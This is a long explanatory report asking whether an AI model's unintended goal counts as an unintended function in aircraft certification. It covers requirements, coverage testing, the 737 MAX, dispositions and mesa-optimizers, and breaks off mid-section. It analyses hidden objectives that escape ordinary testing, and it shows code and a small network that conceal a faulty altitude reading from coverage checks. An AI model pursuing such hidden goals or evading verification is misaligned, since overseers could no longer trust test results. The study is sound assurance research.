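# Whether an AI system's unintended goal is a kind of unintended function

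## The question and the terms it uses

In aircraft certification, an unintended function is something a system does or contains that no requirement calls for. In research on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers want), an unintended goal is an outcome that a trained model tends to bring about across varied situations and that its developers did not want it to pursue. The two ideas come from separate professions but look similar, because in both cases a system has something its makers did not ask for, and ordinary testing can miss it. Whether an unintended goal is a kind of unintended function depends on how each profession defines its terms.

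### Requirements, verification and the defined domain

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, precise enough to check. The *Standard Specification for Verification of Aircraft Systems and Equipment* (2022), which the standards body ASTM International wrote with small aeroplanes in mind, defines an intended function as a capability that the designers mean a system to provide once it is on an aircraft. For each function, the manufacturer writes requirements for how the system should operate and perform, guard against failures, and respond to abnormal inputs or surroundings. These requirements must be more detailed when more is at stake. The music radio in an entertainment system needs only a few broad requirements, while a function that gives the pilot primary flight information needs a much fuller set.

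Verification means confirming, from objective evidence, that the system meets those requirements. Most of the evidence comes from tests. A test case states the inputs, the starting conditions, the steps, the expected result and the pass criteria. The manufacturer has to show which requirement each test case checks. The standard also allows inspection and calculation, which suit some requirements better than testing.

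An engineer who verifies a system in this sense compares it with a list. If the list leaves out something that matters, the system can pass every check and still be the wrong system. If the system does something beyond the list, a test written from the list may never reveal it. The ASTM standard requires testers to find the technical cause of any odd behaviour, but only if they observe it during testing.

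Requirements also hold only under stated conditions. The standard gives the example of a cockpit display for aircraft that fly on instruments, in known icing, and at up to 26,000 feet. The display's requirements and tests should cover all of those conditions. A system's defined domain is the set of inputs and operating conditions for which people write and check requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines this notion more formally for systems that contain machine learning. Its concept paper separates the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which describes them for the learned component alone and gives each parameter a range and a distribution. Either can be called a "defined domain". Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for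 AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the description of the learned component has to be more detailed because developers use it to judge whether their training data is complete and representative.

A domain can leave out a parameter that matters, and checking data against its ranges will not reveal the omission. EASA calls data an "outlier" when it falls outside the range of at least one parameter, which a simple range check will catch. It calls data a "novelty" when it lies inside every stated range but would have counted as outside if the people who drew up the domain had thought of one more parameter. For example, if the domain for a runway camera lists light level and distance but not standing water, a flooded runway on a clear afternoon is inside the domain as written.

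### How a trained model gets its behaviour

Programmers write a conventional flight program instruction by instruction. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets. In one training method, supervised learning, developers supply example inputs with the right outputs. A formula measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In another, reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives positive or negative rewards based on the effects of its actions. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

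Developers can freeze a network's weights after training, so that the network in service computes the same function as the one they tested. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) and EASA's concept paper cover only networks of this kind. Some other systems keep learning while in use.

A policy is the rule, fixed by the trained weights, that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Collision avoidance offers a compact example. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with a simplified open-source system that advises one aircraft how to turn when another comes close. A situation consists of the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and relative heading, the two speeds (both held at 200 feet per second), the time left until the closest approach, and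 the previous advice. There are five possible actions: no conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. An earlier calculation gave every action *a* in every situation *s* a score, Q(*s*, *a*), and the policy π picks the action with the highest score:

π(*s*) = the action *a* for which Q(*s*, *a*) is largest.

The full table of scores is too big for the memory of current aircraft computers, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce its advice in less space.

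This is a rare case in which somebody can check a policy at every point of its defined domain. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, which makes 53,792 situations for each pairing of one of eight times with one of five previous advisories, or a little over two million in all. Christensen and colleagues compared network and table at every one of them. Their best networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of the data, and a small lookup table supplied the right answer for the rest, so the combined system makes no errors on the grid. This was possible because the domain was small enough to enumerate and the right answer at each point already existed. The guarantee does not extend to the continuous space between grid points. They estimate that a grid for the full operating range of the real system would hold about 1.2 billion situations, compared with 53,792 in the simplified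 one. Nobody has a list of all the inputs or a table of right answers for a model that answers questions in ordinary language.

In most cases, then, developers check a sample, and the sample does not settle the rest. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a function *f* gives the right output at the training inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. Now take

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂)…(*x* − *x*ₙ).

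At each training input one of the brackets is zero, so *g* equals *f*. At every other input the two differ for any nonzero *c*, and the difference at a given new input can be made as large as one likes by choosing *c*. The training examples alone therefore give no reason to prefer *f*. Which function a network computes also depends on its architecture, starting weights and learning algorithm, and these often lead to sensible behaviour on new inputs that resemble the old ones. But a good score on the training examples does not imply such behaviour, so developers need other evidence for it. EASA counts confidence in a model's performance on unseen operational data among the main challenges of approving learned components. The training data is a weaker guide to inputs from a different place, time or set of conditions than to unseen inputs from the same distribution.

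Testing has the same limit for conventional programs, since nobody can try every input to those either. But an engineer can read a conventional program and ask which requirement each line serves. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes that the mapping from lines of code to requirements is not straightforward for learned models. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and what the network does with an input depends on the weights.

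### Two worries and one question

Suppose a program runs a cockpit display, and its requirements cover altitude, airspeed, heading and a set of warnings. A programmer added a debugging command that replaces the flight data with a test pattern when someone holds down two particular buttons for five seconds. The command isn't in the requirements, and the programmer forgot to remove it. The program passes all its tests because none of them involves holding down those two buttons. But if a pilot rests a clipboard on the panel, it could hold both buttons down and make the flight data disappear.

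Suppose developers train a delivery drone by reinforcement learning in simulated streets, rewarding it each time it sets a parcel down on a marked landing pad. In every one of those streets, the pad happens to be beside a parked van. The trained drone does well in similar simulated streets. But in a real street where the van is at the far end, it flies over the pad and leaves the parcel by the van. It goes around trees, corrects its course after gusts, and follows the van if it drives off. Nobody wanted parcels delivered to vans, yet the drone brings about that outcome from many starting points and by many routes. Saying that the drone "pursues" the van describes this tendency and does not imply that the drone has thoughts or feelings about vans. The tendency did not show in the simulated streets because any parcel left on the pad was also beside the van. A hidden objective is an unintended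 goal that, like this one, does not show in ordinary behaviour or routine tests.

Given a trained model, a set of written requirements and a defined domain, the question is whether having an unintended goal is enough by itself to mean that the model has an unintended function, as certification engineers use the term. This report does not ask whether every unintended function is a goal, since few people would call the display's forgotten command a goal, though it is an unintended function. The question also concerns the goal itself, not just the behaviour it produces. Someone may agree that no requirement calls for leaving a parcel by a van and still doubt that the goal behind that behaviour is a further unintended function.

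There are three answers to weigh:

1. Every unintended goal is an unintended function. The drone's tendency to end up at vans is something the system does that no requirement calls for, and so it belongs in the same class as the display's forgotten command, however much harder it may be to find.
2. Goals and functions belong to different categories. A function is what a system or one of its parts is for, and a goal is what an agent's behaviour aims at. To ask whether one is a kind of the other is a mistake, rather like asking which part of a car is the driver's destination.
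3. A goal is what explains and predicts many separate behaviours, each of which may be an unintended function. The flight past the pad, the detour round the tree and the chase after the moving van are three such behaviours. The goal is what ties them together and lets an observer say what the drone will do in a street it has never seen.

### Why the choice of words matters

AI developers and researchers already borrow methods from older industries, chiefly the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and spread to fields including car-making, healthcare and high-rise building. They report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their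 safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. How much of the original method has carried over to AI is disputed, and Feakins and colleagues think too little has.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which generative AI systems lack. To speak of a system's "function" is also to assume that somebody has written down what the system is supposed to do. For learned components this is often only partly true. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a classical requirements process has trouble fully specifying such a component's function, and warns that the learning phase can introduce unexpected behaviour that the usual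 activities can neither measure nor prevent.

The word "goal" is also awkward, because certification already uses it for something else. In EASA's concept paper, a goal is a purpose that people set in advance for a pilot and an AI system working together, such as managing the flight profile. The applicant has to identify these goals for each user, so it would almost certainly know about them. Alignment researchers use the word for something they would have to discover in a model after training. A certification engineer and an alignment researcher could therefore both say "this system has no unintended goals" and mean different things.

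The two vocabularies are also beginning to appear in the same documents. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper left out reinforcement learning, the method used to train the imaginary drone. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and covers systems that operate with no human present. In a 2026 discussion paper on its approach to AI, EASA says it wants applicants to provide evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. If unintended goals are unintended functions, a verifier who has ruled out every unintended function has also ruled out unintended goals. Otherwise, a developer could provide that evidence in good faith without addressing what the model pursues.

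## Unintended function in aircraft certification

Aviation engineers mostly encounter the term "unintended function" when they have to show that a system has none. The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) quotes its section 6.1, which says verification must show that the software satisfies its requirements and provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Cofer, an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, writes that the software should implement its requirements "and nothing else".

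Unintended functions are harder to define than intended ones. The *Standard Specification for Verification of Aircraft Systems and Equipment* defines an intended function, but its list of definitions has no entry for "unintended function". The closest term it defines is "defect", which covers any "unexpected or improper behavior", including an altimeter performing its intended function badly. The term "unintended function" is also a little odd if taken literally. If a function is something designers mean a system to provide, it can't be unintended. Engineers evidently use the term more loosely, and not always with the same meaning.

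### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The most careful attempt to define unintended function came from a December 2015 workshop sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The participants wanted a short list of properties sufficient to justify approving any airborne system, software or electronic hardware, however it was built. They arrived at three, the Overarching Properties, which *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains in detail. They avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" because people tend to ignore a written definition when they think they already know the word.

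Most of the work is in the definitions. The *desired behaviour* is everything that the stakeholders need or want the product to do, and everything they want it not to do. It includes whatever the regulations and the safety assessment demand. The *defined intended behaviour* is the record of that, typically a set of written requirements. The *implementation* is the hardware or software that someone wants approved. The three properties then connect these things:

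- **Intent**: the record is a correct and complete account of the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness**: the implementation does what the record calls for, under all known normal and abnormal operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: if the record does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact, meaning none that compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway gives two reasons why innocuity permits a system to contain more than its intended function requires. A team may reuse an existing component and need only part of it, which is acceptable if the team can show that the rest does no harm. Engineers also make design decisions that create new requirements, which the industry calls "derived requirements", and someone has to check that these introduce no new hazard. Holloway acknowledges that the group assumed the three properties were sufficient but had not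 conclusively demonstrated it.

The difference between Intent and Innocuity is useful for analyzing the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

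Nobody at Boeing wanted MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor, but pushing the nose down in response to a steep reading was its intended function. An engineer searching the software for functions that no requirement called for would have passed over MCAS, because the requirements included it. The problem was that they also allowed a single faulty sensor to command the tail over and over. Boeing's redesign changed the specification so that MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once for each steep-angle event. Holloway describes the general pattern without mentioning the 737. A product with errors in its requirements lacks Intent, but may still possess Correctness, and may or may not possess Innocuity. The industry still counts such a case as a failure.

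Certification identifies unintended functions by comparing a system with a record, so what people wanted matters only to the extent that it was recorded. MCAS was therefore a badly specified intended function, while the cockpit display's forgotten debugging command is an extra function. The definition of an unintended goal instead compares a model's behaviour with what its developers wanted.

### Three readings of one phrase

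With MCAS set aside, "unintended function" still has three readings.

On one reading, an unintended function is something the system does, under some circumstance, that no requirement calls for. Cofer's "and nothing else" fits this reading. So does Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding*, which summarises the third of the three properties as the product doing nothing it is not supposed to do. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, draw the requirements and the implementation as two overlapping shapes. The overlap contains functions that were both requested and built, correctly or incorrectly. Requirements outside the overlap are unimplemented. The part of the implementation outside the overlap is "unspecified function", which they describe as only possibly unintended. That is sensible, since a programmer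 may add something useful that everyone wanted but that isn't in the requirements.

On another reading, an unintended function is an extra part, meaning code or a circuit that no requirement accounts for. The formal wording of Innocuity concerns parts. On a third reading, an unintended function is a harmful effect. Innocuity forbids an extra part only if its impact is unacceptable, and Holloway's informal version is "do no wrong things", where wrong means unsafe. Cofer also moves to this reading. After asking for software that does nothing else, Cofer proposes surrounding a learned component with monitors. Cofer grants that the component "may still contain surprises" but counts the result as free of unintended functionality because the surprises cannot affect safety.

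An extra part, an extra behaviour and harm usually occur together, but not always. The debugging command is an extra piece of code that produces an extra behaviour, and that behaviour, blanking a pilot's instruments, is harmful. A leftover routine that nothing can call is an extra part with no behaviour. A display that redraws itself slightly more often than required has an extra behaviour but probably harms no one. The imaginary delivery drone that leaves parcels beside vans plainly has an extra behaviour, quite possibly a harmful one, but it is much harder to say which part of the drone is extra.

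### From "function" to "behavior"

DO-178C covers software. Engineers who develop whole aircraft and their systems use a companion document, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), now in its ARP4754B edition. *Comparative analysis and implementation recommendations for ARP4754B and ARP4754A* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this edition replaced the term "unintended function" with "unintended behavior". It lists the replacement among changes that clarified concepts and aligned definitions with related standards, and gives no separate reason for it. SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026) also uses the new term, and says the edition emphasizes looking for unintended behaviors while engineers integrate and test systems.

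The old term is still in use. *Aircraft Level Integration Testing to address loss of function* (2026), a Transport Canada circular, is about "unintended behaviour", but it quotes a passage from ARP4754B on tests for "unintended functions (i.e., not consciously part of the design)". In the United States, the FAA circular that recognises these guidelines, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), refers to the earlier edition, ARP4754A. DO-178C still uses "unintended functionality".

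"Behavior" suits the first of the three readings, which has practical support. Transport Canada observes that undesired behaviours can arise from gaps in the requirements or from unanticipated interactions. Suppose a dip in electrical power makes one computer restart, and a second computer treats the missing signal as a sign that the aircraft has landed. Each computer may be meeting its requirements, but the aircraft does something nobody specified, and engineers could not fix the problem by removing a part. Aviation therefore faced unintended behaviour that could not be traced to an extra part before anyone proposed putting a neural network on board.

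Engineers look for unintended behaviour directly. They corrupt signals, simulate failures one after another, interrupt the power, and try unusual combinations of pilot inputs. They also run some unscripted tests and watch for anything odd during scripted ones. These methods can reveal unintended behaviour, but Transport Canada concedes that tests can never establish that none remains.

The change of word makes it easier to call a delivery to a van "unintended". It helps less with the goal behind the delivery, because a goal that explains many behaviours may not itself be a behaviour.

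### The argument for absence

For software, engineers have a more systematic argument that unintended functions are absent. Tests written from the requirements may never run code that has no link to any requirement. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, addresses this weakness by having developers measure how much of the code the tests reach. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reproduces the official three-step explanation of how this measurement supports that argument.

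1. Engineers write tests for every requirement, with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones, and confirm that the program gives the required results. This shows that the intended functions are present and work.
2. They record which parts of the code ran during those tests. The result is the structural coverage.
3. They account for every part that did not run.

If the tests show that all the intended functions work, and those same tests reach all the code, then no code is left over to do something else. The official explanation describes structural coverage as a way to "support demonstration of absence" that gives a greater level of confidence, but not proof.

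The third step needs judgement. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* lists four things that a gap in coverage may reveal. The tests may not fully cover a requirement, so engineers add more. The requirements may be inadequate, so engineers write the missing one and test it. The code may be dead, meaning that a design error left in code that cannot run and serves no requirement, and engineers normally remove it. Or the code may be deactivated, such as an option that another airline ordered, and engineers must show that it cannot switch on by accident. DO-178C adds the broader term "extraneous code" for code that traces to no requirement, including dead code.

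The display's debugging command illustrates the argument. No requirement mentions the two buttons, so no test holds them down, and the coverage report lists the lines behind them as never run. An engineer looks for a requirement that those lines serve and finds none. The code is extraneous and must be removed, although it isn't dead in the strict sense, because a clipboard pressing on the buttons can trigger it.

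To close a coverage gap, engineers must write any new test from a requirement, not from the unexecuted code. If they took the expected result from the code, the test would pass whether or not a requirement called for that behaviour. Running a line counts only if someone also compares its behaviour with the requirement it serves. Without these rules, the programmer of the debugging command could test that the two buttons bring up the test pattern, pass the test, and report full coverage.

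Writing a missing requirement can turn an unintended function into an intended one without any change to the code, once the safety specialists accept the requirement. Nobody can therefore tell whether a function is unintended by examining the software alone. There are good reasons for allowing this. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that nearly every substantial program acquires structure that nobody could have worked out from its top-level requirements, and derived requirements exist to document it.

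### A worked example

The more harm software could do, the more thoroughly the tests must cover its code. DO-178B requires statement coverage at levels A, B and C, meaning that every statement runs at least once. Levels A and B also need decision coverage, meaning that every decision, such as the expression checked by an "if" statement, comes out both true and false. Level A, for software whose misbehaviour could be catastrophic, needs a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition, an elementary true-or-false item inside a decision, can change the decision's outcome by itself. Level D does not require structural coverage.

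A small cockpit program might control a landing-gear warning lamp and pass the altitude to a display. The lamp must come on if the pilot presses a lamp-test button (A), or if the gear is up (B) and the flaps are in the landing position (C). The decision is "A or (B and C)". Three conditions make eight combinations, but Hayhurst and Veerhusen give four tests that satisfy the strictest measure. The table lists all eight, along with the results of a faulty version in which the programmer misplaced the brackets.

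| A: button | B: gear up | C: landing flaps | Among the four tests? | A or (B and C) | Faulty: (A or B) and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | | off | off |
| no | no | yes | yes | off | off |
| no | yes | no | yes | off | off |
| no | yes | yes | yes | on | on |
| yes | no | no | | on | **off** |
| yes | no | yes | yes | on | on |
| yes | yes | no | | on | **off** |
| yes | yes | yes | | on | on |

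Four tests are enough because comparing them in pairs shows the effect of each condition. The second and sixth rows differ only in the button, and the lamp changes, so the button affects the lamp by itself. The second and fourth rows show the same for the gear, and the third and fourth for the flaps. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests under this measure, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five real avionics units. For 36 independent conditions, running every combination at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, while the strict measure can be met with 37 tests.

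The last column shows that full coverage doesn't even guarantee that the intended function is right. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and those tests fully cover its code, but its lamp-test button does nothing unless the flaps are in the landing position. Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that tests of this kind are good at catching a wrong operator or variable, but less reliable at catching misplaced brackets.

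Now suppose the programmer has also added something nobody asked for. The altitude, *h*, is a whole number of feet from 0 to 50,000, and the display should show it. The code reads:

```
display := h;
if h = 12345 then display := 0; end if;
```

The display shows zero at exactly 12,345 feet. The testers try 0, 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 feet and get the right answer each time, and they are very unlikely to try 12,345. But the coverage report shows that the comparison was never true and that the statement after "then" never ran. Even statement coverage, the weakest measure, reveals the branch. An engineer then looks for a requirement that mentions 12,345 feet and finds none.

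The programmer could have produced the same behaviour with arithmetic:

```
display := h - h * (1 / (1 + (h - 12345) * (h - 12345)));
```

Division here is whole-number division, which drops any remainder. At 12,345 feet the squared difference is 0, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1, and the display shows *h* − *h*, which is zero. At any other altitude the squared difference is at least 1, so the program divides 1 by at least 2, gets zero, and displays *h*. The two versions agree at every altitude, but the second has no branch and no comparison. The example has to avoid comparisons because they count as decisions even inside an assignment. A single test at 5,000 feet runs the whole line, and the line contains no decisions to which the stricter measures would apply. Coverage is therefore complete and every test passes, although the display still shows zero at 12,345 feet.

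Showing the wrong altitude is also an error in an intended function, since the program was required to show the correct one. The same is true of the debugging command, which replaces flight data that the display should be showing. Behaviour that nobody requested will often break a requirement. This doesn't help the testers, though, because they would notice the broken requirement only if they tested at 12,345 feet.

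A human reviewer would probably question such a strange formula, and certification includes code reviews. But the same problem comes up in less contrived ways. If the program looked up each altitude in a stored table of 50,001 values and one value were wrong, the code would be a single ordinary-looking line, and one test would cover that line.

Structural coverage finds extra parts of a program, but it finds an extra behaviour only when that behaviour has its own part that the ordinary tests do not run. Relying on this is reasonable for conventional software, because a programmer who wants a program to do something special in special circumstances nearly always writes a branch. The argument that a program has no unintended behaviour therefore depends on this habit at least as much as on logic.

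### Why one test can cover a neural network

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A neuron, or unit, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function. The program that runs the network uses the same few lines of code to do this for every unit.

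The faulty altitude display can serve as an example again. Let *r*(*z*) equal *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a common choice for the simple function. Then a network with four units can compute:

display = *r*(*h*) − 12345 *r*(*h* − 12344) + 24690 *r*(*h* − 12345) − 12345 *r*(*h* − 12346)

Up to 12,344 feet, only the first term is above zero, and the display shows *h*. At 12,345 feet, the second term becomes −12,345 and cancels the first, so the display shows zero. From 12,346 feet up, the last three terms cancel one another, and the display shows *h* again. The network therefore behaves exactly like the two programs above.

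The code that runs it contains a loop over the four units and one comparison, which checks whether a sum is positive. In a test at 5,000 feet, the first unit's sum is positive and the other three are negative. This one test therefore runs every line and makes the comparison come out both true and false, which is full coverage by even the strictest measure.

An engineer might prefer to check whether the tests have switched each unit both on and off. That takes two tests, because all four units are on at 20,000 feet and off at 0 feet. The testers tried both altitudes, and the display is right at each.

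Changing the last three multipliers to zero produces a network that shows the correct altitude everywhere. It runs the same code as the faulty network and differs only in those three stored numbers. Both networks have these multipliers and use them at every altitude, so the faulty one has no part that the correct one lacks. With only four units, someone could find the problem by working through the formula. A practical network may have millions of weights, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that humans cannot interpret them.

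This also undermines the third step of the argument for absence, in which an engineer takes a piece of code and looks for the requirement it serves. Cofer writes that "nothing" in a learned component's source code "can be traced to design intent". The same code would work for a network that reads runway markings or one that recommends a cruising altitude. An engineer can still trace a whole network to a requirement, such as estimating the aircraft's distance from the centreline, but cannot trace particular weights to a requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, in its 2024 roadmap for AI, expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions trace to requirements. That expectation is hard to reconcile with Cofer's point unless tracing the component as a whole is enough.

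Innocuity has the same problem. It applies to any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require. If the requirement for the whole network justifies every weight in it, the network has no unrequired parts and satisfies Innocuity without any testing. If each weight needs its own requirement, the entire network is unrequired, because no weight has one. Neither reading distinguishes the faulty altitude display from the good one. An engineer can still ask whether the network has extra behaviours or harmful effects, but can no longer look for them by searching for unrequired parts.

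Regulators have so far avoided the hardest version of the problem by starting with less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace network that advises pilots on cruising altitude, for which the FAA and the company have agreed on what evidence will be enough. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where structural coverage is not an objective even for ordinary software. For more critical uses, engineers are trying other approaches, including Cofer's run-time monitors and safety arguments built on the Overarching Properties. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents one such argument for a network that helps steer a landing aircraft.

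## Unintended goal in alignment research

An unintended goal is an outcome that a trained model *tends* to bring about. The imaginary delivery drone already tended towards vans during training, although nothing in its behaviour there showed it. Philosophers call this kind of tendency a disposition. A thing can be disposed to respond in a certain way under certain conditions even if those conditions never arise, as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a thing has a disposition, and this disagreement affects what a test can show about a hidden objective.

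### Dispositions, finks and masks

Most philosophers once accepted what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, a thing has the disposition to give response *R* in trigger condition *C* if and only if it would give *R* if *C* came about. For the drone, *C* might be "the van is away from the pad" and *R* "leave the parcel by the van". If the analysis were right, a tester could settle whether the drone has the disposition by moving the van and watching.

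The philosopher C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined an "electro-fink", a device that detects the touch and immediately makes the wire dead. Until then the wire is live, yet it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact. That wire would conduct if touched, though it isn't live beforehand. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast and sensitive circuit-breaker would work like the first device.

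A fink adds or removes a disposition, while a mask, which some philosophers call an antidote, leaves the disposition in place and blocks the response. For example, thick packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck but doesn't change the glass. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) describes an irascible man who wants to avoid losing his temper. He could remove his irascibility by taking a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, or he could bite his tongue and remain as irascible as before.

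The drone could encounter a fink, such as an operator's monitor that detects when the van is away from the pad and loads a corrected network before the drone arrives. It could also encounter a mask, such as a hatch lock that opens only above a pad, so that the drone flies to the van and hovers there but cannot release the parcel. In both cases, a tester who moves the van will find no parcel beside it, although the drone had the disposition when the test began. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a parcel may end up by a van after a dispatcher types the wrong address, which only mimics the disposition.

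To repair this, Lewis proposed that, roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that, together with the trigger, would cause the response if the thing kept that property for long enough. In a network with frozen weights, the weights are the natural candidate for that property. This deals with the monitor, because the question becomes what the drone would do if it kept its original weights. It doesn't deal with the lock, because the drone keeps its weights and the parcel still doesn't drop. One could add "and nothing interferes", but Bird argues that nobody can list every possible antidote. A blanket clause such as "other things being equal" risks making the definition trivial, because any failure to respond could be put down to other things not being equal.

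Manley and Wasserman offer another repair, in which a thing has the disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the situations where the trigger occurs. This suits trained models, whose policies often give probabilities, and it allows one model to have more of a disposition than another. But someone has to decide which situations count and how much weight each gets. A defined domain with a distribution for each parameter, as EASA describes, would supply the weights, though only for situations its designers thought of.

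The hardest case for trained models is one where the interference comes from inside the model. Suppose further training leaves everything in the drone's network that steers it to vans, but adds something that cancels the steering whenever the van and the pad are apart. Does the network still have a disposition to deliver to vans? The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that a glass is not fragile if it has a built-in property that would remove its fragility on impact, though several others reject this. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reach a conclusion close to Choi's about people who follow rules. They deny that an agent has a straightforward disposition hidden behind contrary ones if some of those contrary ones are internal and fairly permanent. A developer may care less about whether the network has the disposition than about how permanent the cancelling is, because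 the drone is still a risk if later training could remove the cancelling and leave the steering.

Many dispositions also have more than one trigger and more than one response. Ryle called these "multi-track". Dennett's *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives the example of a bank balance, which expresses the bank's disposition to honour payments up to some amount, charge at a certain rate, hand out notes from its machines, and so on indefinitely. A goal would have to be a multi-track disposition. The drone's detours and its pursuit of a moving van are different responses to different triggers, and a developer who trains away the pursuit may leave the other responses unchanged.

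### Three accounts of having a goal

On the dispositional account, a system has a goal if it reliably brings about some outcome from varied starting points and despite varied obstacles. The working definition of an unintended goal is of this type. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote a classic version by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which says that a creature desires an outcome if it tends to do whatever would produce that outcome in a world where its beliefs were true. Because of the condition about beliefs, the drone's flight to a billboard with a picture of a van is still evidence of the goal, even though the drone has not reached a van. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the account to software agents built on a language model and placed in a simulated town. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident,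 invited them, and asked what activities they would like.

A tester gathers evidence on this account by varying the circumstances and checking whether the outcome stays the same. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes such a test for AI systems, using only behaviour so that outside auditors can run it. Evaluators give ambiguous instructions, try to redirect the system, and follow its actions over many turns. A system that keeps returning to one objective scores higher than one that switches to the most recent goal. However, a sample of behaviour fits more than one disposition, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) stresses. Any number of flights in the training streets would fit both a drone that seeks pads and a drone that seeks vans.

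Calling the goal "unintended" adds only a fact about the developers, that they did not want the system to pursue that outcome. If a network has the goal of returning parcels to vans, that goal could be unintended at a firm that wants parcels left on pads and intended at a firm that uses the same network and wants them returned.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, one traces the machine's electrical state through to its output. From the design stance, one uses knowledge of the program and assumes that each part works as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational player with certain information and the goal of winning, and works out its best move. A person playing against a strong program can usually use only the intentional stance.

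In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires. One objection is that the strategy works on everything, even a lectern, which stays put just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett replies that the strategy gives us no predictive power in this case, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing. People can choose whether to adopt the strategy, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

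On this account, the evidence for a goal comes from testing whether it predicts the system's behaviour in new situations better than a simpler description does. The goal is unintended if it correctly predicts behaviour that the design stance gets wrong. An observer who takes the design stance towards the drone expects it to go to the pad, because its developers built it for that. In a street where the van is elsewhere, this prediction fails and a prediction based on the van succeeds. Dennett also accepts that two rival interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. An observer who considered only the training streets would be in that position.

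On the internal account, whether a system has a goal depends on something inside it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The learning algorithm that trains a network is an optimizer, and its objective, such as reward, is called the base objective. If the network it produces is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

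"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the difference with a maze. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn the objective of reaching doors or the objective of reaching red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

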